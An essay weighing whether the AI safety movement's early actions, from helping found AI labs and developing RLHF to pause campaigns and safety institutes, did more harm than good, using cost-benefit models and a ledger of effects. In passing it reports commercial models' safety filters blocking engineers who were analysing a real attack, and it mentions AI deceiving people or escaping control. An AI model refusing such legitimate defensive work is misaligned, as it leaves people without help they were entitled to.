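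Helping to start an AI company can be a permanent mistake, because the people who helped can't shut it down if they change their minds. Thomas Austin, a landowner, was in a similar position after he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting in 1859. He expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Information also improves with time, and an example in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* helps show the value of that improvement. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20.

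Suppose the funder could wait three years and learn for certain whether the grant would do harm. It would then avoid the harm, so waiting would be worth 40 units minus the benefit lost to the delay. If the delay removed a tenth of the benefit, waiting would be worth 36 units, well above the 20 from acting at once. If it removed two thirds, as in the recruiting example, waiting would be worth only about 13. So the same risk of harm can justify postponing one grant but not another. If the funder learned nothing in those three years, it would only have lost time.

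*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a further reason for caution when any one of several people can act on behalf of everyone. Suppose several well-meaning people could each start an AI company, and doing so would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each of them estimates the value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, so any one person has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the company would do good. A single person who makes this mistake will go ahead, whatever the others conclude. With *N* people, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.84^*N*, or about 50% for four people and 82% for ten.

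Nobody in this model is selfish, and nobody's judgement is biased on average. The remedy is for each person to ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If four people can act, and such projects are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each should go ahead only if the project's value looks greater than 1, not just above 0. People can also pool their information or vote. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended certain genetic experiments until a conference at Asilomar in California had agreed on safety guidelines.

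The curse fits OpenAI's founding only partly, since Musk and Altman also wanted to beat Google. It fits the publication of dangerous ideas better. For example, Janus's silence about chain-of-thought prompting could delay the technique only until someone less worried published it. A voluntary pause is fragile for the same reason, because if it works only when every leading company joins, the least worried company can ruin it.

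Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most others with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, which is the opposite of the selection effect that defenders of early action allege. Both effects could exist, since people may celebrate whistleblowers and blame AI donors, but neither side has counted the successes and failures.

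### Is a pause worth more later?

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman explained why he supported the 2023 statement on extinction but not the letter calling for a six-month pause. He expects AI to advance far faster once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Before that, six extra months would add little to the years available for preparation. But if researchers had only two months to make a very powerful system safe, six more would quadruple their time. He also thinks politicians would be more willing to act once the danger was obvious.

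Shulman fears that an early pause might use up the chance of a later one. If only the most worried companies or countries paused, the least worried would gain influence. Campaigning for a pause also takes political goodwill that he would rather use for alignment research and for helping governments supervise the companies. He would look more favourably on a binding agreement among all the great powers.

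Katja Grace (2026), in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, answers people who want to pause, but not yet. She doubts that governments could stop AI at exactly the right moment, because stopping takes time, and the danger would keep growing while they tried. She also thinks a first pause would make a second one easier, since governments would already have systems for it and the public would have seen that progress can be controlled. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that the nearer AI comes to matching human workers, the more money companies would have to give up by stopping.

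Grace's readers were divided. One pointed out that COVID lockdowns left many people more hostile to such measures, so doing something once doesn't always make it easier to repeat. Another thought an early pause could discredit the idea if it let China catch up or did little to reduce the risk, and considered it about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later pause. A third noted that the US government had recently acted quickly to restrict new models. Others replied that halting public releases is much easier than halting development.

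Events in 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI paused only after alarming incidents, as Shulman would expect. But its training pauses lasted weeks at most, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop just as its models were becoming more valuable, which fits Dickens's argument. The failed 2023 request for a pause did not prevent employees and company heads from calling for a slower pace in 2026. But nobody paused in 2023, so this can't show whether a real pause would have used up the public's patience.

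Cotra and Piper take a middle position in *Is it time for a pause?* They think the most important pause is the one just before AI can replace humans entirely, but they would start slowing down now and slow down more later. Holden Karnofsky similarly wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would pause immediately if it were up to him, because adequate security and alignment methods might take years or even decades to develop. Even someone who accepts Shulman's timing has reason to prepare early, since governments would need to negotiate terms and find ways to check that nobody was secretly training large models.

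### When advocates did wait

Open Philanthropy held back from much policy work because, as it explained in late 2020, it often could not tell whether achieving a particular goal would make AI safer or more dangerous. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower standards. Open Philanthropy therefore favoured research, scholarships, career advice and training for officials, along with a few policy goals it thought were clearly helpful.

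Waiting did not produce much clarity. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021), who led Open Philanthropy's policy grants, reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues. He found little agreement even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk, and perhaps less than a few years earlier. He advised people to build credibility for a "crunch time" when the most important decisions would be made, which he guessed would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. A year later, *Components of strategic clarity* still described pervasive uncertainty about what to do.

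When ChatGPT turned AI into a political issue, advocates had no agreed set of laws to propose. California's SB 1047 did not appear until February 2024. If they had started drafting earlier, they might have saved a year or so while politicians were unusually attentive. However, a law written in 2018 might have aimed at the wrong technology. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Amending an existing bill was probably quicker than starting from nothing, though.

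Open Philanthropy's decision to train people while it waited on policy seems to have worked fairly well in Britain, where safety researchers were ready to join the government's taskforce in 2023. But it was not consistently cautious. Its list of 37 grants at least partly motivated by AI governance includes the $30 million for OpenAI. That grant endorsed a company Open Philanthropy could not control, yet it later hesitated to support regulation, which legislators can amend.

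Advocates also waited to criticise the companies. Ngo can find very few posts from before ChatGPT that discussed the field's reluctance to challenge them. He recently discovered that he had strongly downvoted one of these posts when it appeared, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI, and says he is horrified by how sycophantic he was. Matuschak's *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a 2022 essay in which Grace made a related complaint, that the field had come to treat slowing AI down as not even worth trying.

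This silence may have preserved good relations and helped safety researchers get jobs at OpenAI, but waiting probably hurt advocates more than it helped them in this case. Good relations did not save the Superalignment team, and criticism would probably have had the most effect while OpenAI was small and needed the field's approval.

### Costly to delay, or costly to reverse?

The table sorts the main actions by how much of their safety benefit they would lose if delayed, and by how easily people could undo their effects if they turned out badly.

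| | Cheap to delay | Costly to delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | The pause letter; company safety frameworks while models were weak | Training researchers; AI safety institutes; state AI laws |
| **Hard to reverse** | Introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel; the grant to OpenAI; dismissing Altman | Public warnings about AI; founding Anthropic; developing RLHF |

Several of these placements are debatable. If OpenAI's board had waited, it might have lost its chance to dismiss Altman, because he was already trying to remove Toner, but a few more weeks might also have let the directors win over some of the staff. Training is easy to reverse in that a programme can change its curriculum or close, but it can't recall graduates who now build more powerful models. If companies had obeyed the pause letter, Shulman would move it to the bottom row, because he thinks society may get only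 one chance to pause. Grace would call the letter costly to delay.

RLHF and Anthropic belong in the bottom right corner only if their defenders are right about the benefits. Anthropic's founders believed that a newcomer would soon be unable to catch up, so waiting would probably have kept them out of the race. Someone who thinks the race didn't need another competitor would see that as a reason to wait. Delaying RLHF would have done real harm if Christiano's argument about overhangs is right, but otherwise it would have done little harm or even helped.

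If advocates had delayed only the actions in the bottom left corner, they would have avoided some of the most criticised decisions and kept nearly all the benefits of training researchers and testing models. For example, they could have recruited students without endorsing OpenAI. Public warnings are a harder case because they attract both researchers and entrepreneurs. *Superintelligence* set Hobbhahn on the path to Apollo, but Musk and Altman also recommended it in the year before they founded OpenAI. If Bostrom had delayed the book by three years, he might have weakened one influence on OpenAI's founders, but Hobbhahn would have had to find his way into the field without it.

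## What does a fair tally show?

Among the best-known results of early action, benefits slightly outnumber harms, but a fair tally can't yet show which are larger in total. The answer depends mainly on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the advocates and how much danger each lost year adds. A commenter on *What just happened?* hoped that someone would estimate the harm from speeding up the race "using numbers instead of just vibes". Nobody appears to have published such a calculation.

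### Rules for counting

A fair tally follows five rules:

1. Choose the actions before looking at how they turned out.
2. Include actions that changed nothing, and decisions not to act.
3. Compare every action with the same counterfactual.
4. Weight each effect by its size.
5. Apply symmetric attribution, which means crediting harms and benefits to the movement by the same standard of causation.

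Funders are best placed to follow the first rule because they have complete lists of what they paid for. But a grant-maker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety projects, once admitted that the fund had not kept good track of grants that did harm. He could not name the ten worst, though the fund was working on the problem.

People who start from famous arguments instead miss events on both sides of the tally. For example, former employees, Nobel laureates and advocacy groups campaigned to stop OpenAI from becoming an ordinary for-profit company. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, OpenAI's nonprofit lost general control of the company but kept a special right to overrule it on safety and security. That is probably a success, though few people on either side of the dispute mention it.

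One forgotten harm involves the July attack on Hugging Face. According to an account that henryaj quotes, the company's engineers tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters, meant to stop hackers, blocked the engineers' requests because they contained real attack code. If safety advocates deserve credit for such filters when they work, the tally should also include this small backfire.

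The second rule applies to evidence about AI as well as to the movement's projects. Someone who became more worried when Microsoft's Sydney insulted its users should become a little less worried each time a later chatbot doesn't.

Two commenters on *What just happened?*, Lukas and Tom, disagreed about what to compare the AI safety movement with. Lukas argued that people make a problem worse only if it ends up worse than if they had done nothing. By that test, he thought the movement had helped, because people would know less about aligning today's models if it had never existed. Tom accepted this, but compared the movement with alternatives such as refusing to join the companies or to make models more capable, and thought it had plausibly done worse than those. Lukas replied that animals would be better off if the effective altruists who chose to work on AI had worked on animal welfare instead,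 but it would be odd to accuse them of harming animals.

Only Lukas's comparison can identify a backfire, because a backfire leaves the world more dangerous than not acting would have. Tom's comparison measures missed opportunities, which also matter, but it requires an alternative that people could have carried out. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* describes a hypothetical company where safety-minded staff would need to be half the workforce to win a dispute but are only 5%. Critics who blame those staff for not fighting are comparing the outcome with a victory that was not possible.

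### Broad blame and narrow credit

The clearest argument for symmetric attribution is Habryka's rule that anyone who counts harms broadly must count benefits just as broadly. He proposed it in March 2026 to a reader who thought field-building had probably been "strongly net negative" if it was responsible for the three companies, but who was unsure whether their founding should count. Habryka listed the movement's long public record of concern, its altruistic motives, its years of work on the problem, and its position as one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. He thought these might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

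Habryka's list needs as much scrutiny as the charge that activism backfired. A reputation for foresight reduces risk only if it leads people to act on the movement's advice, and the movement has damaged that reputation by helping to found the companies. But his rule holds even if his estimate is wrong.

The table uses invented units to show what happens when people break the rule. Under a broad standard, the movement is responsible for everything it contributed to, including ChatGPT on one side and governments' interest in AI safety on the other. Under a narrow standard, it is responsible only for what clearly would not have happened without it.

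| | Broad credit (12 units of benefit) | Narrow credit (3 units of benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad blame (10 units of harm)** | +2 | −7 |
| **Narrow blame (2 units of harm)** | +10 | +1 |

The two consistent tallies, +2 and +1, are positive only because of the numbers in this example. If the harms were 12 and 3 units and the benefits 10 and 2, the consistent tallies would be −2 and −1. Broad blame with narrow credit would still give a bad result (−10), and narrow blame with broad credit a good one (+7). So in both cases, the way someone mixes the standards determines whether the result is good or bad.

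Applying the same standard to harms and benefits can shrink one more than the other. If other engineers would soon have built ChatGPT but nobody else would have studied how models deceive people, a narrow standard removes most of the harm and leaves the benefit. That result is legitimate if whoever made the tally also honestly asked who would have replaced the safety researchers. If the broad and narrow tallies have opposite signs, a fair account reports both.

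### One large backfire and many small successes

Even if people remember backfires more readily than successes, as the selection objection holds, the net effect of activism may still be negative. Imagine 99 successes that each reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and one backfire that increases it by 2 points. Someone who remembers the backfire and only five of the successes will conclude that activism raised the risk by 1.95 points. Counting all 99 successes still leaves an increase of 1.01 points. Similarly, one successful treaty could outweigh 99 blunders.

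Random sampling, the usual remedy for selection effects, can make things worse here. A researcher who draws 20 of the 100 actions has an 80% chance of missing the backfire and concluding that every action did good. If she draws it and scales her result up to all 100, she will overestimate the net harm about ninefold. She would do better to examine all of the largest actions and take a random sample of the rest.

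The grant-maker at the Long-Term Future Fund described the same problem in terms of coin flips. He thinks no action meant to improve the long-term future can have much more than a 60–70% chance of doing so, and he hopes that many slightly favourable bets will add up to a good result. With 100 independent bets of equal size, each with a 55% chance of gaining one unit and a 45% chance of losing one, the chance of coming out ahead is about 82%. If the bets tend to fail together, even with a correlation of only 0.1 between any two, that chance falls to a little over 60%. Adding one bet fifty times as large, equally likely to win or lose, to the 100 independent bets would lower the chance from 82% to about 50%.

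AI safety resembles the less favourable versions. Many of the movement's projects depended on the same beliefs, such as the belief that a position inside a leading company brings influence. A few companies also account for much of the possible harm.

### When does early action break even?

The model that weighed alignment teams' safety work against acceleration also works for the whole movement, in years rather than weeks. Let *b* be the percentage points of risk that the successes removed, *a* the number of years by which advocates sped up AI, and *c* the percentage points of risk that each lost year of preparation adds. Then

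net benefit = *b* − *a* × *c*

Early action breaks even when it has sped up AI by *b* ÷ *c* years, or two years if *b* is 2 and *c* is 1. The next table keeps *b* at 2 points and varies the other two.

| Acceleration (*a*) | *c* = 0.25 points a year | *c* = 1 point a year | *c* = 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | +1.98 | +1.92 | +1.75 |
| One year | +1.75 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Four years | +1.00 | −2.00 | −10.00 |

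The successes matter most when acceleration is short. If the acceleration is one month, a threefold error in *c* hardly changes the result. If it is four years, the same error lowers the result by 8 points, which is four times the whole benefit. Doubling *a* always has the same effect as doubling *c*, because the model multiplies them.

Published guesses about *a* range from a few days for Christiano's own work to an upper limit of four years for the whole movement. Christiano has given a general reason to expect a low figure. He said that even if he tried to speed up AI full time, he would be a small part of that effort, but he is a much larger part of the work on safety. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives rough figures of about 300 technical safety researchers in 2023 and at least 100,000 people in machine learning. By headcount, one person's share of the safety work was more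 than 300 times as large as their share of machine learning.

Headcounts may be misleading, however. One of Christiano's questioners pointed out that if safety advocates understand where AI is going better than most researchers do, they can speed it up far out of proportion to their numbers. The development of GPT-3 gives this objection some force, since a fairly small group at OpenAI, several of them worried about safety, scaled it up while much larger organisations hesitated.

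The value of *c* is even harder to estimate, because people disagree about whether it is positive. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the alignment problem is 10–20% solved and probably won't be finished in time. If the total amount of useful work doubled every two years, finishing would take about another four and a half to six and a half years. Losing a year would then be very dangerous if AI that could escape human control arrived near the end of that period. It would matter less if such AI arrived in two years, when the work would be far from finished either way, or in twenty, when it would be long complete.

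Others, including Bergal, doubt that people would have used the extra time well. A commenter on *What just happened?* asked what advocates would have done with the time if they had avoided anything that might speed up AI. Other companies and universities would have kept making progress, and the advocates would have approached politicians as outsiders, with no warnings from company heads to quote. This is a reason to think *c* is small for the years before ChatGPT, but not for the years just before AI becomes dangerous.

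For people who think dangerous AI is not coming, speeding up AI was a benefit of the movement, even though its members meant to do something else. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that even a democratic, well-designed pause could do significant harm if the AI it restricted would never have turned against people but would have helped the economy and medical research.

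By contrast, the overall level of danger affects the sign less than one might expect. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, roughly a sevenfold reduction. If this shrank *b* and *c* equally, from 2 and 1 to about 0.29 and 0.14, the break-even point would still be two years. The stakes would be lower, but anyone who thought early action had done net harm would have no reason to change their mind.

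The sign of *c* has to be settled first, because if losing years of preparation does no harm, no amount of acceleration can make the record negative. Among people who think losing those years is dangerous, *a* matters most because their estimates of it differ widely.

The model also treats *a* and *b* as separate, but they often aren't. A company can't easily sell an AI model that misbehaves, so research that makes one model safer may also speed up development of the next one. Marks thinks this is basically inevitable. Anyone who leaves RLHF out of the harms must therefore leave out at least some of its benefits too.

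The model also doesn't cover everything at stake. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* mentions that people using AI to seize power could be worse than AI seizing power itself. It also warns that controlling AI systems could be a serious wrong if they have interests of their own. Either possibility could make reducing the risk of AI takeover less valuable than it looks.

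### The ledger

The next table summarises the evidence on the main actions. The first five rows list harms on the assumption that faster AI is more dangerous. The last column shows how confident one can be about what would have happened without each action.

| Action | Direction | Size, if known | Evidence of an effect | Confidence in the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing DeepMind's founders to investors | Harm | Founding perhaps up to three years earlier | Good | Low |
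| Warnings that influenced OpenAI's founders | Harm | Unknown | Good for influence | Low |
| Grant to OpenAI | Probably harm | $30 million | Weak | Low |
| Founding Anthropic | Unclear | One more leading competitor | Good | Moderate for its founding, low for its effect on risk |
| Developing RLHF | Unclear | Guesses from a few days to ten weeks of acceleration | Moderate | Low |
| Research by alignment teams | Benefit | Unknown | Moderate, mostly from companies | Low |
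| Training researchers | Benefit | About 20 careers changed by one BlueDot course | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI safety institutes | Benefit | Fixes to some safeguards; better-informed ministers | Good | Moderate |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Benefit | More safeguards but no long halt | Good | Moderate |
| Pause letter | Little effect | No company paused | Weak | Low |
| Dismissing Altman | Possibly harm | Loss of two board seats | Moderate | Low |
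| SB 1047 | Benefit | Probably helped SB 53 to pass | Moderate | Moderate |
| Provoking the industry's political committees | Possibly harm | At least $54 million in spending | Moderate | Low |
| Keeping dangerous ideas private | Benefit | Probably small | Weak | Low |

Six of the 14 entries lean towards benefit and five towards harm. But most of the entries are actions that people already argue about, so the list breaks the first rule. It also has hardly any null results, although many small projects probably changed nothing. Adding OpenAI's nonprofit and the filters that hindered Hugging Face would make the count seven to six, and a longer search would change it again.

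The size of the effects matters more than their number. The actions that helped to start AI companies might have had the largest effects, but their counterfactuals are among the hardest to judge. The institutes and frameworks have better evidence behind them, but their demonstrated effects are modest. Most of the acceleration from founding the companies has already happened, while much of the value of trained researchers depends on what they do next. Bergal expects future field-building to speed up AI much less than past field-building may have done, because so many people without any interest in safety now invest in AI.

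The rows also can't simply be added up, because they overlap. Geoffrey Irving's career contributes to RLHF, the alignment teams and the British institute. Fellowship graduates do much of the alignment teams' research, so crediting both the fellowships and the research in full counts the same work twice.

Even so, the ledger helps show what each side has to believe. Suppose each lost year adds one percentage point of risk. If the movement sped up AI by three months, its successes had to reduce risk by only a quarter of a point to offset this. Better safeguards, a capable government institute and a thousand more researchers could plausibly have done that. If the movement sped up AI by four years, its successes had to reduce risk by 4 points, which is a fifth of the total if the risk would otherwise have been 20%. Nothing in the ledger demonstrates a benefit of that size.

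### Published verdicts

People who know the field well have reached very different verdicts, partly because they were answering different questions.

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Karnofsky putting the chance that his actions will turn out to be good at "50+ε%", barely better than a coin toss. He was talking about his own work, not the movement's record. He thinks people always overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that each new consideration pushes the odds closer to even. He says almost any work on AI also affects policy and may push it the wrong way. Even alignment research affects policy, by changing how solvable the problem looks. He still thinks the work is worth doing.

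*A brief list* itself gives about a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but calls this a loosely held guess. The estimate doesn't measure how much good or harm the work did. If there were a 60% chance that the movement had reduced risk by 1 point and a 40% chance that it had increased risk by 3, the expected effect would be a 0.6-point increase in risk. Someone could therefore agree that the record is probably positive and still wish the movement had never started.

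The Long-Term Future Fund's grant-maker could see a strong case either way. He thought people near him had probably helped cause some of the worst acceleration of the previous decade, and did not find it plausible that the harm was small. He concluded that they should be much more careful, but not that they should give up.

In a 2021 online question-and-answer session, Christiano disagreed with this focus on harm. He said that when people seriously try to do good, the risk that their work won't matter is typically far more important than the risk that it will do net harm. He thought people overestimate how much damage they could do by accident, because changing the world a great deal usually takes deliberate effort. He accepted that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end through unforeseeable side effects. But such effects are about as likely to help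 as to hurt, so they give little reason to avoid a particular project.

He made an exception for people who seek political power or try to undermine others' plans, and said he did neither in his own research. That exception may cover much of what critics complain about, such as efforts to gain influence by building a leading AI company.

When asked how his research might look harmful a century later, Christiano listed several possibilities in rough order of plausibility: crowding out better researchers, persuading people of things that turned out to be false, giving irresponsible projects a respectable cover (which is close to Ngo's complaint about OpenAI), and, last, speeding up dangerous AI. Speeding up dangerous AI became the main charge against him after ChatGPT appeared the following year.

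A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* went further than Christiano and doubted that the movement as a whole had made much difference. The commenter argued that companies would have studied the inside of their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box. If so, both the harms and the successes are small, and the main loss is the other good that the movement's money and people could have done. Another reader replied with a rough count of citations to recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind led, OpenAI followed, and other companies were far behind, which broadly matched a ranking of how seriously they take safety. Customers of all these companies presumably dislike black boxes, so the pattern suggests that concern about safety affects who does the research, though it doesn't show that the research has made AI much safer.

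### If nobody can judge the counterfactual

Ngo declines to judge the net record. He says that deciding whether faster AI was bad for the world takes large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably. He also declines to estimate the benefits of alignment teams, for a similar reason.

If Ngo is right that nobody can tell how the world would have gone without the movement, neither its critics nor its defenders can show whether it did more harm than good. Marks is willing to change course if alignment research has made things worse, but finding that out requires the assessment that Ngo thinks is impossible.

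Ngo's main charge is different and easier to defend. He says that people who promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the opposite, and that their arguments were flexible enough to fit almost any result. Someone can check what people promised and worked on without estimating how either affected the chance of extinction. Lukas objected that many of these people had accepted faster AI because they thought other benefits outweighed the harm. To show that they reasoned badly by their own standards, Ngo would need to weigh that harm against the benefits. Tom replied that if they had originally promised only to advance alignment, people should still trust them somewhat less for changing the justification later.

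Ngo would go further and treat any appeal to a very uncertain counterfactual as a rationalisation by default, unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. A practical argument for this rule is that people who ask for money or power to reduce AI risk should have to give evidence, while a critic who merely declines to trust them needs less. But the rule must also apply to critics who go beyond withholding trust, because someone who says that the movement should have stayed silent, or that a fellowship should close, is also guessing about what would happen otherwise.

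Lukas agreed that reasoning about counterfactuals is hard and that people often rationalise, but saw no good alternative. He feared that a community strict enough to prevent rationalisation would also have to rule out many useful strategies. Another commenter suggested that people who worry about rationalisation should rely more on standard methods, because others can check the results.

The effects of small actions are the easiest to check. A fellowship can compare the applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, and a company can compare how it treats models just above and below a threshold. Ngo's doubt applies much more strongly to the founding of OpenAI, which happened only once. Most of the possible harm comes from that founding, so better evidence about fellowships and frameworks would improve many estimates in the tally without settling the total.
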